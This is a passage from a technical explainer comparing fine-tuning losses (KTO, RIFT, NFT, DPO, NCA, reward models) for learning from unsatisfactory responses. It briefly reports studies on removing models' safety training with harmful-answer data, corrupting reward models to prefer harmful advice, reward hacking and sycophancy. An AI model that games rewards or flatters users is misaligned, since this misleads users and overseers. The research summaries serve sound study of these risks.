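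Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable responses. The reference point is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, which is the average of $s$ over the current model's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average $s$ over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. If the model makes desirable responses more likely through a crude change that raises $s$ for all responses, the reference point rises too and cancels the gain.

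For C, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda_U = 1$ and the reference point at zero, the loss starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.48 when C's probability halves. The loss approaches zero slowly. It reaches 0.25 only when C is 59,000 times less likely, and the gradient with respect to C's log-likelihood is then still three quarters of its starting size. A real response of a hundred tokens would need only a cut of about 10% in each token's probability to become that much less likely. Still, KTO keeps lowering the probability of a failed response long after NFT would have stopped.

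The weights handle unbalanced data. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

For the 30 good replies and 70 promises, with $\lambda_U = 1$, this puts $\lambda_D$ between 2.3 and 3.5. The range comes from experiments rather than theory, and a lower value may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxicity. NFT's automatic balance corresponds to a ratio of 1.

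### The evidence for KTO

The main experiments split preference pairs into separate examples, labelling the better response desirable and the worse one undesirable. In evaluations by GPT-4, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a version of Mistral-7B, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered accuracy to 49.5%.

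Training on examples made from pairs could still benefit from the pairing, so Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they deleted 90% of the desirable responses, which left ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.3. Llama-7B still did better than with DPO on the full data. In the second, they kept only one response per prompt. Mistral-7B then beat the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% when trained with DPO on over three times as much data.

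These results show that pairs aren't necessary, but they establish little else. In the first test, DPO was a weak baseline, because the paper's comparison found that preference methods barely improved on SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the second, the gap is smaller than the error margins of about 3.6 points on each figure. The models are also several generations old. The worse response in a pair may still be satisfactory, so the experiments never tested KTO on labels from a specification. Later work has mostly accepted the loss and applied it elsewhere. For example, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that don't generate text from left to right.

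### RIFT: signed rewards

The simplest way to use an unpaired label is to multiply the SFT loss by a reward, positive for good responses and negative for bad ones. For bad responses this is gradient ascent, with no lower limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, keep the logarithm for good responses and replace it with the plain probability for bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho>0}\bigl[\rho\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho<0}\bigl[\rho\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

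where $\rho$ is the reward, +1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for an incorrect one in most of their experiments. The name stands for "reward-informed fine-tuning". The replacement comes from the approximation $\log p \approx p - 1$, which is accurate only near $p = 1$. Liu and colleagues chose it for its stability.

C's contribution to this loss falls from 0.12 to 0.06 when its probability $p$ halves, and to zero when $p$ reaches zero. The push on C's logit is $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 at the start and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues presumably apply the loss to each token, since they explain their design using token probabilities and the push would be negligible if the loss were applied to a long response as a whole.

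They also prove that minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward. However, the bound involves dividing by the probability of the least likely response in the data, which makes it too loose to guarantee anything useful for real responses.

Each model generated eight answers to each of several thousand math problems in a single round before training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks.

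| Model and training problems | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

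RIFT has the best score in every row, beating rejection fine-tuning by 1.8 to 11.4 points. Liu and colleagues tried KTO only in the first row's setting, where it scored 35.8. They stress that RIFT needed half as much memory as KTO or DPO because it has no reference model, but a developer using KTO or DPO could avoid much of the extra memory use by computing the reference likelihoods in advance.

The failures probably don't explain the gains. RIFT with a negative reward of zero is rejection fine-tuning, so the two should have differed only in that reward, but Liu and colleagues also trained RIFT with a different software library and a learning rate five times lower. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 hardly affected the result (37.5, 36.8 and 37.2, within the spread between runs). If penalising failures added eleven points, a fourfold change in the penalty should probably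 have changed the result more. In the loan example, the failures account for only 13% of the first downward push on C, and SFT on the good replies accounts for the rest. A RIFT run with the negative reward at zero and everything else unchanged would show whether the failures explain the gains.

### What each method needs

| | NFT | KTO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Pass or fail, or a probability of passing | Desirable or undesirable | A positive or negative score |
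| Responses per prompt | Several, with both labels | One is enough | One is enough |
| Other inputs | Pass rate of each prompt, old token probabilities | Reference likelihoods, mismatched responses | None |
| Source of responses | The old policy | Any | Any |
| Balance between labels | Automatic | Set by hand for the dataset | Fixed by the rewards |

NFT is the most demanding method because its formula holds only if the failures come from the old policy, so it isn't suited to a file of complaints about some earlier assistant. It also doesn't help on prompts that the model always fails, where help is most needed. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes ways around the same problem in GRPO, such as DAPO's resampling and RL-ZVP, which draws a training signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds SFT on a stronger model's correct answers for these prompts, on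 the grounds that penalties alone give no guidance toward a solution.

KTO and RIFT accept any labelled response, but neither accounts for how hard a prompt is. A failure counts the same whether the model always fails that prompt or almost never does. RIFT's fixed rewards could also become badly unbalanced. With 20 successes and 980 failures, the negative rewards would add up to nearly ten times the positive ones. At least a third of the responses in RIFT's math experiments were correct, so those experiments don't show whether training would still work with such an imbalance.

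### Wrong labels

Suppose the bank's grader wrongly fails reply B half of the time. With unlimited data, rejection fine-tuning and NFT then have the same target, in which B has a probability of 0.2 instead of 1/3, so training on the failures does no extra harm. In a small batch, however, NFT directly lowers the probability of a wrongly failed reply, and it does so most strongly where a grading mistake is most likely. If 15 of 16 replies pass, the one that fails gets a weight of −0.94, fifteen times the size of the +0.06 that each of the others gets. Likewise, if only one reply to a hard prompt passes, and it passes wrongly, it gets +0.94, which is again fifteen times the size of any other weight.

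As the model improves, a larger share of the failing labels are wrong. Suppose the grader fails every bad reply but also wrongly fails 3% of good ones. If 70% of the replies are bad, nearly all the failing labels are right, but if only 1% are bad, about three-quarters of the failing labels are wrong.

In theory, KTO has some protection against wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence fades as its likelihood rises or falls very far, so KTO eventually ignores a response labelled "desirable" if the rest of the training keeps making it less likely. They acknowledge that KTO may ignore correct but difficult examples for the same reason. The protection also comes late, because every response starts at $s = 0$, where its influence is almost at its greatest, and the influence fades slowly at $\beta = 0.1$.

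Their second argument is about contradictory preferences. If most people prefer one response and a minority prefer another, the best policy under DPO can still give the minority's choice more probability, whereas a KTO update always makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. The comparison is uneven, because DPO's best policy also makes the majority's choice relatively more likely than it was in the reference model, though the increase may be too small to make it the more probable response.

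Correcting for unbalanced data weakens KTO's protection. With $\lambda_D = 3$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, the loss on balance pushes up the probability of any reply that passes more than a quarter of the time. If the grader wrongly passes the soft promise D three times in ten, the passes have a total weight of $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ and the failures 0.7, so the loss pushes D's probability up.

As an extreme case, Chaudhry trained a model with GRPO on labels assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on the counting problems fell from 67.3% to 47.7% in a single run. Random labels favour no answer on average, so the drop probably came from accumulated noise.

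NFT can use a grader's uncertainty. Chen and colleagues show that the label $g$ in their loss can be any number between 0 and 1, and that the target then weights each response by its chance of passing. A developer who grades every reply five times, as Glass and Miron did, could give a label of 0.6 to a reply that passes three times, instead of counting it as a full success or failure.

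## How does this differ from reward-model and preference-based training?

NFT, KTO and RIFT all use labels on individual responses. The best-known way to train a chat assistant instead uses comparisons between responses. It trains a reward model on those comparisons, then uses the reward model to train the policy.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps.

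1. Contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. For 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the fine-tuned model wrote new responses and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then made high-scoring responses more likely.

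The second step relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

Reward-model training minimises $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking, where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response and $r^-$ that of the other. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. A score difference of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

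Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted chance that people will prefer one response to another. The rewards therefore show which response is better and by how much, but not whether any of them is good enough. OpenAI shifted the rewards so that responses written by its contractors averaged zero, but a single constant can't set a separate threshold of acceptability for each prompt.

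The third step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores are unreliable. Suppose the bank's reward model gives the good replies A and B a score of 2, the soft promise D a score of 1 and the flat promise C a score of 0. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

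| | A | B | C | D | Promises (C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 70% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 28% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 8% |

If passing replies had a reward of 0 and failing ones minus infinity, the best policy would be the success-conditioned policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. With finite rewards, the best policy always gives failing replies some probability.

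### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the sampling. They start from the best policy for the objective above, written with its rescaling factor $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a real model. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

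$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, the term cancels when this expression replaces $r$ there. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Bigr)$$

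The rewards of A and C differ by 2, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss is lowest when the ratio of A to C has grown by a factor of $e^2$, from 0.33 to 2.46. The best policy in the table above has the same ratio.

DPO is itself a contrastive likelihood loss. SPIN uses essentially the same formula, a smooth version of the referenced margin loss, without human comparisons. A developer could also apply it to A and C, because only one of them passes the specification. DPO is a preference method because of the source of its pairs and the argument behind $\beta$.

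That argument fails when the grader is consistent. If A beats C every time, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference between their rewards, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. The gradient does shrink as the gap grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting that shrinks it, the model could degenerate.

### When both responses fail, or both pass

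If the developer samples pairs of replies from the original bank model, 42% of the pairs contain one passing reply and one failing reply, 49% contain two failing replies, and 9% contain two passing replies. Under the stricter specification, where only 2% of replies pass, 96% of pairs contain two failing replies.

Suppose that labellers compare the flat promise C with the soft promise D, and 99% of them prefer D because it is less blatant. If each reply is a single token and the developer trains only on this pair with $\beta = 1$, DPO's loss is lowest when D has a probability of 0.73 and C has 0.04. The model then breaks the rule more often, even though every label was correct. The share of promises rises from 70% to 78%, and the probability of the good reply A falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

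Comparisons between D and a good reply would counteract this, but they are scarce when few replies pass. The instructions to labellers matter too. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A customer who wants the loan might well find a promise more helpful than "I can't say".

Pass-or-fail labels don't record which response people prefer when both pass. Suppose A and B both comply, but three quarters of customers prefer B because it offers to explain what the bank looks at. Rejection fine-tuning would leave A twice as likely as B, as it was at the start, while DPO with $\beta = 1$ would make B one and a half times as likely as A. Developers can use both kinds of information by removing the pairs in which both responses fail and keeping those in which both pass.

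### The approaches compared

| | Contrastive loss on specification labels | DPO on preference pairs | Reward model with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label says | The response meets the specification or doesn't | One response is better than another | One response is better than another |
| What is learned | A policy | A policy | A scorer, then a policy |
| New samples during training | Usually none, though NFT draws them every round | None | Throughout |
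| Extra models | None, or a reference model | A reference model | A reward model, a reference model and, with PPO, a model that predicts future reward |
| What can be exploited | Grading mistakes and gaps in the specification | Any feature that happens to separate preferred from rejected responses | Any response that the reward model overrates |

DPO removes the reward model, which requires work beyond its training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats the reward model as a separate product that needs its own validation, and counts each update to it as a change in what all later policies are trained to do.

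How responses are sampled affects the last row of the table. A fixed dataset contains a limited number of mislabelled responses, but a policy that keeps generating new responses can produce one that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and training then makes that response more common.

### Learning from scores

To train on numerical scores with DPO, a developer has to turn them into pairs, which discards how large the differences are. Chen, He and colleagues, in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose two losses that use the scores directly. For $K$ responses with scores $r_i$, they compute weights and model scores:

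$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}} \qquad\qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The first loss, InfoNCA, comes from a guessing game. One of the $K$ responses came from the best policy and the others from the reference model, and the task is to work out which. The weights are the right odds, and training makes the model's odds match them:

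$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_i w_i \log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With two responses and $\alpha$ approaching zero, all the weight goes to the better response and the loss becomes DPO's. The second loss, NCA, considers each response alone and asks whether it came from the best policy or the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_i\Bigl[w_i\log\sigma(s_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-s_i)\Bigr]$$

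If the four loan replies appear once each with the scores above and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.40 for A and B, 0.05 for C and 0.15 for D. Both losses begin by raising the probability of replies whose weight exceeds 1/4 and lowering the others. InfoNCA ultimately fixes only the ratios between the replies' probabilities, while NCA sets a target probability for each reply. With $\beta = 1$, NCA's targets are 1.6 times the original probability for A and 0.22 times for C. The targets can't all be met, because the four probabilities would add up to 0.67 instead of 1. This happens because the derivation assumes the replies are sampled from the reference model, which would produce C six times as often as D, but the example includes each reply once. The main dataset in the paper breaks this assumption too, since its responses come from various other models.

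NCA controls absolute likelihoods, but its labels are still relative. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the weights, so four failures with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0 get the same weights as four good responses with scores of 7, 7, 6 and 5.

Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 64,000 instructions, each with four responses that GPT-4 had scored. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

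| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9 | – |
| DPO, best response against one other | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against all three others | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

People liked DPO with three pairs per prompt about as much as the new losses, so much of the gain in the last column may come from using more responses, regardless of the loss. In a separate test, Chen, He and colleagues kept the best response and varied the number of worse ones. Using three worse responses instead of one raised the average result from 81.9 to 83.5 out of 100, a small but direct benefit from adding them.

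NCA's lead was larger on reasoning. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, the 7B model averaged 35.7% on eight reasoning, coding and math tests with NCA and 25.5% with DPO, up from 24.5% before training. But this model had not been through SFT on the correct solutions, so NCA may just have taught it to imitate them. A larger model that had already been through this SFT improved only from 56.3% to 57.9% with NCA and fell to 50.1% with DPO.

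### Several methods on the same data

The comparison is clearest when every method is trained on the same data. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran an early comparison of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They trained one model to imitate the better response in each pair and another to score the better response above the worse. They tested how well each model identified good responses, using average log-likelihood per token as the imitation model's score.

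Training a scorer worked much better than imitating good responses when responses differed by degree, as with summaries that people had ranked. When responses were simply right or wrong, the two methods did about equally well. In one of these right-or-wrong tests, the team had models write new versions of about 500,000 Python functions from public code and labelled each version by running its tests. Training a scorer on the correct and incorrect versions barely improved on imitating the correct ones.

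This is evidence against the value of training on failures when the labels are pass-or-fail, and it agrees with Sarangi and Sinha's theory that contrast adds nothing when every response that can pass always passes. NFT's gains on math are evidence for it. Askell and colleagues note that their imitation models were unusually strong because they had already been trained on a lot of similar Python. They also tested scorers rather than policies, so their result doesn't settle how either kind of training would change what a model writes.

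In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 390 unsafe questions, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal, and used them to undo the safety training of four open models. SFT trained the models to imitate the unsafe answers, while DPO and ORPO trained them to prefer those answers to the refusals. The team then made two of the models safer again by training them on public preference data that favoured safer answers. Three language models judged the resulting models' answers to 1,900 other unsafe questions by majority vote.

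ORPO was the most effective method for making the models unsafe and the only one that worked on Gemma 2. SFT with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough to compromise every model except Gemma 2. DPO was less effective at making models unsafe but was generally the best at restoring safety, although it reduced Llama 3.1's general abilities somewhat.

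Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ORPO's SFT term, which teaches the model what to say instead of refusing. As evidence, they looked at which words Gemma 2's middle and later layers favoured on one harmful question. The layers favoured hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" instead of apologies after DPO, but words belonging to a harmful answer after ORPO. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, DPO had likewise led a model away from an answer without leading it to a suitable one.

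Their account of the repair is less certain. They suggest that imitation copies the wording of safe answers while DPO learns the preference behind them. However, the two tasks used different datasets. The unsafe answers were set against formulaic refusals, whereas the repair data paired varied answers, one merely safer than the other. This difference could explain the reversal just as well as the direction of training could.

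In October 2026, Puri and Prakash compared reward-model training with SFT and DPO in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They generated 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice on one subject, either medicine or finance, and labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. They fine-tuned two existing reward models on the pairs, and trained the language models underlying them with either SFT on the harmful answers or DPO on the pairs. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer in 799 new pairs covering eight subjects.

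| Model and training subject | Language model before | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The reward models had favoured the harmful answer in essentially none of the pairs beforehand. (The paper gives 97.6% elsewhere for the first reward model.) A routine check could easily miss the change, because the Llama reward models lost only about five points on a standard benchmark. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. It then favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of the pairs, so narrow training alone accounts for little of the effect.

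The figures exaggerate the gap between DPO and the reward models. Puri and Prakash measured the language models by their plain likelihoods, but DPO trains the change in likelihood from the start of training. A model that strongly preferred sound advice at first could shift a long way toward harmful advice and still give sound advice the higher likelihood.

The language models' written answers are more relevant to the choice between imitation and contrast. On eight open-ended questions, SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while DPO models gave none in 800 answers, even though DPO had moved Llama's preferences further than SFT had. Imitating harmful answers was again the more dangerous way to train on them, at least in a single short run. Nobody trained a policy against the corrupted reward models, so the experiment doesn't establish how harmful such a policy would be.

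### Where failures enter developers' pipelines

Developers usually combine several of these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples. The developers tested code, checked whether responses followed instructions, and discarded those that failed.

Olmo 3's training introduces unsatisfactory responses at the DPO stage. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. Nobody graded the pairs, because the developers assumed that the larger model's response was better. They filtered only the preferred responses, expecting mistakes in the rejected ones to make the contrast more useful. Further SFT on the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but pairing them with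 worse responses made them useful again. This is strong evidence that contrast can improve a model after imitation has stopped helping.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained generates the failed responses itself. This stage used a version of GRPO on about 100,000 prompts, with programs and a language model grading the responses. The table shows the 7B reasoning model at each of the three stages.

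| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO accounts for nearly all the later gain in coding and none of the gain in following instructions.

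Ungraded pairs can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied an Olmo 3 model whose DPO data was half ungraded pairs and half pairs judged by a GPT model. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the ungraded pairs alone.

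Other developers leave out preference pairs or use them late. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's probabilities on text the model wrote. It attributes essentially all of its gains to better training tasks and none to new algorithms. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. In both pipelines, failed attempts affect training mainly through reinforcement learning, where the model generates them itself.

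### The case for reward models and fresh samples

A reward model is most useful where no program can check a response and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Once trained, it can score any number of new responses, as it did with responses to 31,000 unlabelled prompts in OpenAI's experiment. The results of Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained to score responses learns more than one trained to imitate them when quality is a matter of degree.

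Fresh samples keep the training data up to date with the model's mistakes. If training nearly eliminates the bank's flat promise first, six sevenths of the negatives in a fixed dataset still contain it, whereas most failures among new samples would be soft promises. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every domain tested. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of new samples from the effect of learning from failures, because SFT included neither.

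A contrastive likelihood loss can use fresh samples too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every failure on a prompt the same weight, however likely the model is to repeat it. Its method, ConSPO, keeps GRPO's sampling but uses a loss similar to InfoNCA's, which penalises a failure more when the model is more likely to produce it. A small model that averaged 33.5% on seven math benchmarks reached 40.0% with GRPO and 44.4% with ConSPO.

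### The case against them

A learned reward model can be wrong, and optimising against it tends to exploit its errors. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because they could suffer from reward hacking at large scale. DeepSeek also abandoned models that score each reasoning step, partly for the same reason. Askell and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem with code, where picking the top-scored answer from a larger set of samples didn't always improve the result.

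Replacing the reward model with a program removes this source of error, but a policy can still exploit weak tests. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once led to less reward hacking than training on them in stages.

DPO does not require sampling during training or maintaining a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, although their models had at most 6 billion parameters. A reward model also does not protect against bad preference data, since it would be trained on the same misleading comparisons that harm a DPO model.

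Fresh sampling can also fail at the start. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed and reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples fixed this. A strong model may not need that step. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. When a model can't yet produce a passing response, offline training has the advantage that it can use one from another source, as it did for Olmo 3 with responses from the larger Qwen model.

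## Where does the probability taken from unsatisfactory responses go?

Probabilities sum to 1, so when training makes one response less likely, others must become more likely by the same total. A passing response in the loss can take up some of the lost probability, but the loss does not determine which responses receive the rest. In the loan example, where each reply has its own logit, penalising the flat promise C raised the probability of the soft promise D along with that of the good replies. A real network uses the same weights for all replies instead of a separate logit for each, so an update that makes one response less likely also changes the probabilities of responses that are not in the loss.

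### Training only on wrong answers

Most of the probability taken from wrong answers went to right ones in one experiment. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 math problems. Each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked them. One run used only the right answers and another used only the wrong ones. For comparison, the team also ran PPO and GRPO, which use both.

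The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@k, the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
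| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on its mistakes did nearly as well as the GRPO model on a single attempt. It also kept its ability to find a solution in many attempts, which training only on right answers reduced. AIME has only 30 problems, so its differences at 256 attempts amount to a few problems. The gap between training on wrong answers and training on right ones was even larger for Qwen3-4B. With its step-by-step "thinking" mode on, Qwen3-4B solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. Training it on wrong answers with that mode off brought it to 94.0%, while training on right answers didn't improve it.

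Zhu and colleagues explain this with the gradient on each token. Their method, like RIFT, penalises the token's probability rather than its logarithm, so the probabilities of ordinary words in a wrong answer, which are near 1, barely change. The lost probability goes to alternatives that the model already favoured. The penalty on a mistake disappears once the model stops sampling it.

This works only if the alternatives the model favours are good. The original model solved 63% of MATH problems at the first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts, so a correct answer was usually among the likely alternatives. Only 2% of replies meet the bank's stricter specification, so the most likely alternatives to a failed reply there are other failed replies.

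With unlimited samples, and leaving aside how the loss averages over length, the run trained on right answers and the run trained on wrong answers would have had the same gradient. This is because making all the wrong answers less likely is the same as making a right one more likely. I think their results differ mainly because each problem had only eight samples. As with NFT, training on the failures protects right answers that the model didn't happen to sample.

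The experiment used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at math for their size. Accuracy also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Adding the right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

### The squeezing effect

A year earlier, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) had described a much less helpful pattern, in which penalising an already unlikely response concentrates probability on the model's top choice. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the preferred responses less likely.

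The softmax formula shows how. When training minimises $\log p_c$, it raises every other logit $j$ by $p_j$. A reply becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average logit does, weighted by probability. For a small step, that condition is

$$p_j > \sum_{k\neq c} p_k^2 - p_c(1-p_c)$$

If the developer penalises the flat promise C, the right-hand side is −0.18, so all the other replies gain. If the developer penalises D instead, which has a probability of only 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.32 and only C gains. With a learning rate of 1, repeated penalties on D have this effect:

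| | A | B | C | D | Promises (C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 70% |
| After one step | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 76% |
| After three steps | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 92% |

Every penalty was correct, since D does break the rule, and the assistant now promises loans more often.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when reinforcement learning penalises any token other than the most likely one, the most likely token's logit rises the most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse onto the dominant answer. But the model that Zhu and colleagues trained on its own mistakes kept nearly all its variety.

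The source of the penalised responses probably explains much of this conflict. Penalising likely responses flattens the distribution, while penalising unlikely ones sharpens it. If a developer penalised a model's own samples at random, the two effects would cancel exactly on average, because the model samples each response in proportion to its probability. They don't cancel in the same way with an off-policy dataset, because it can contain responses that the model would almost never give, and training penalises them again on every pass.

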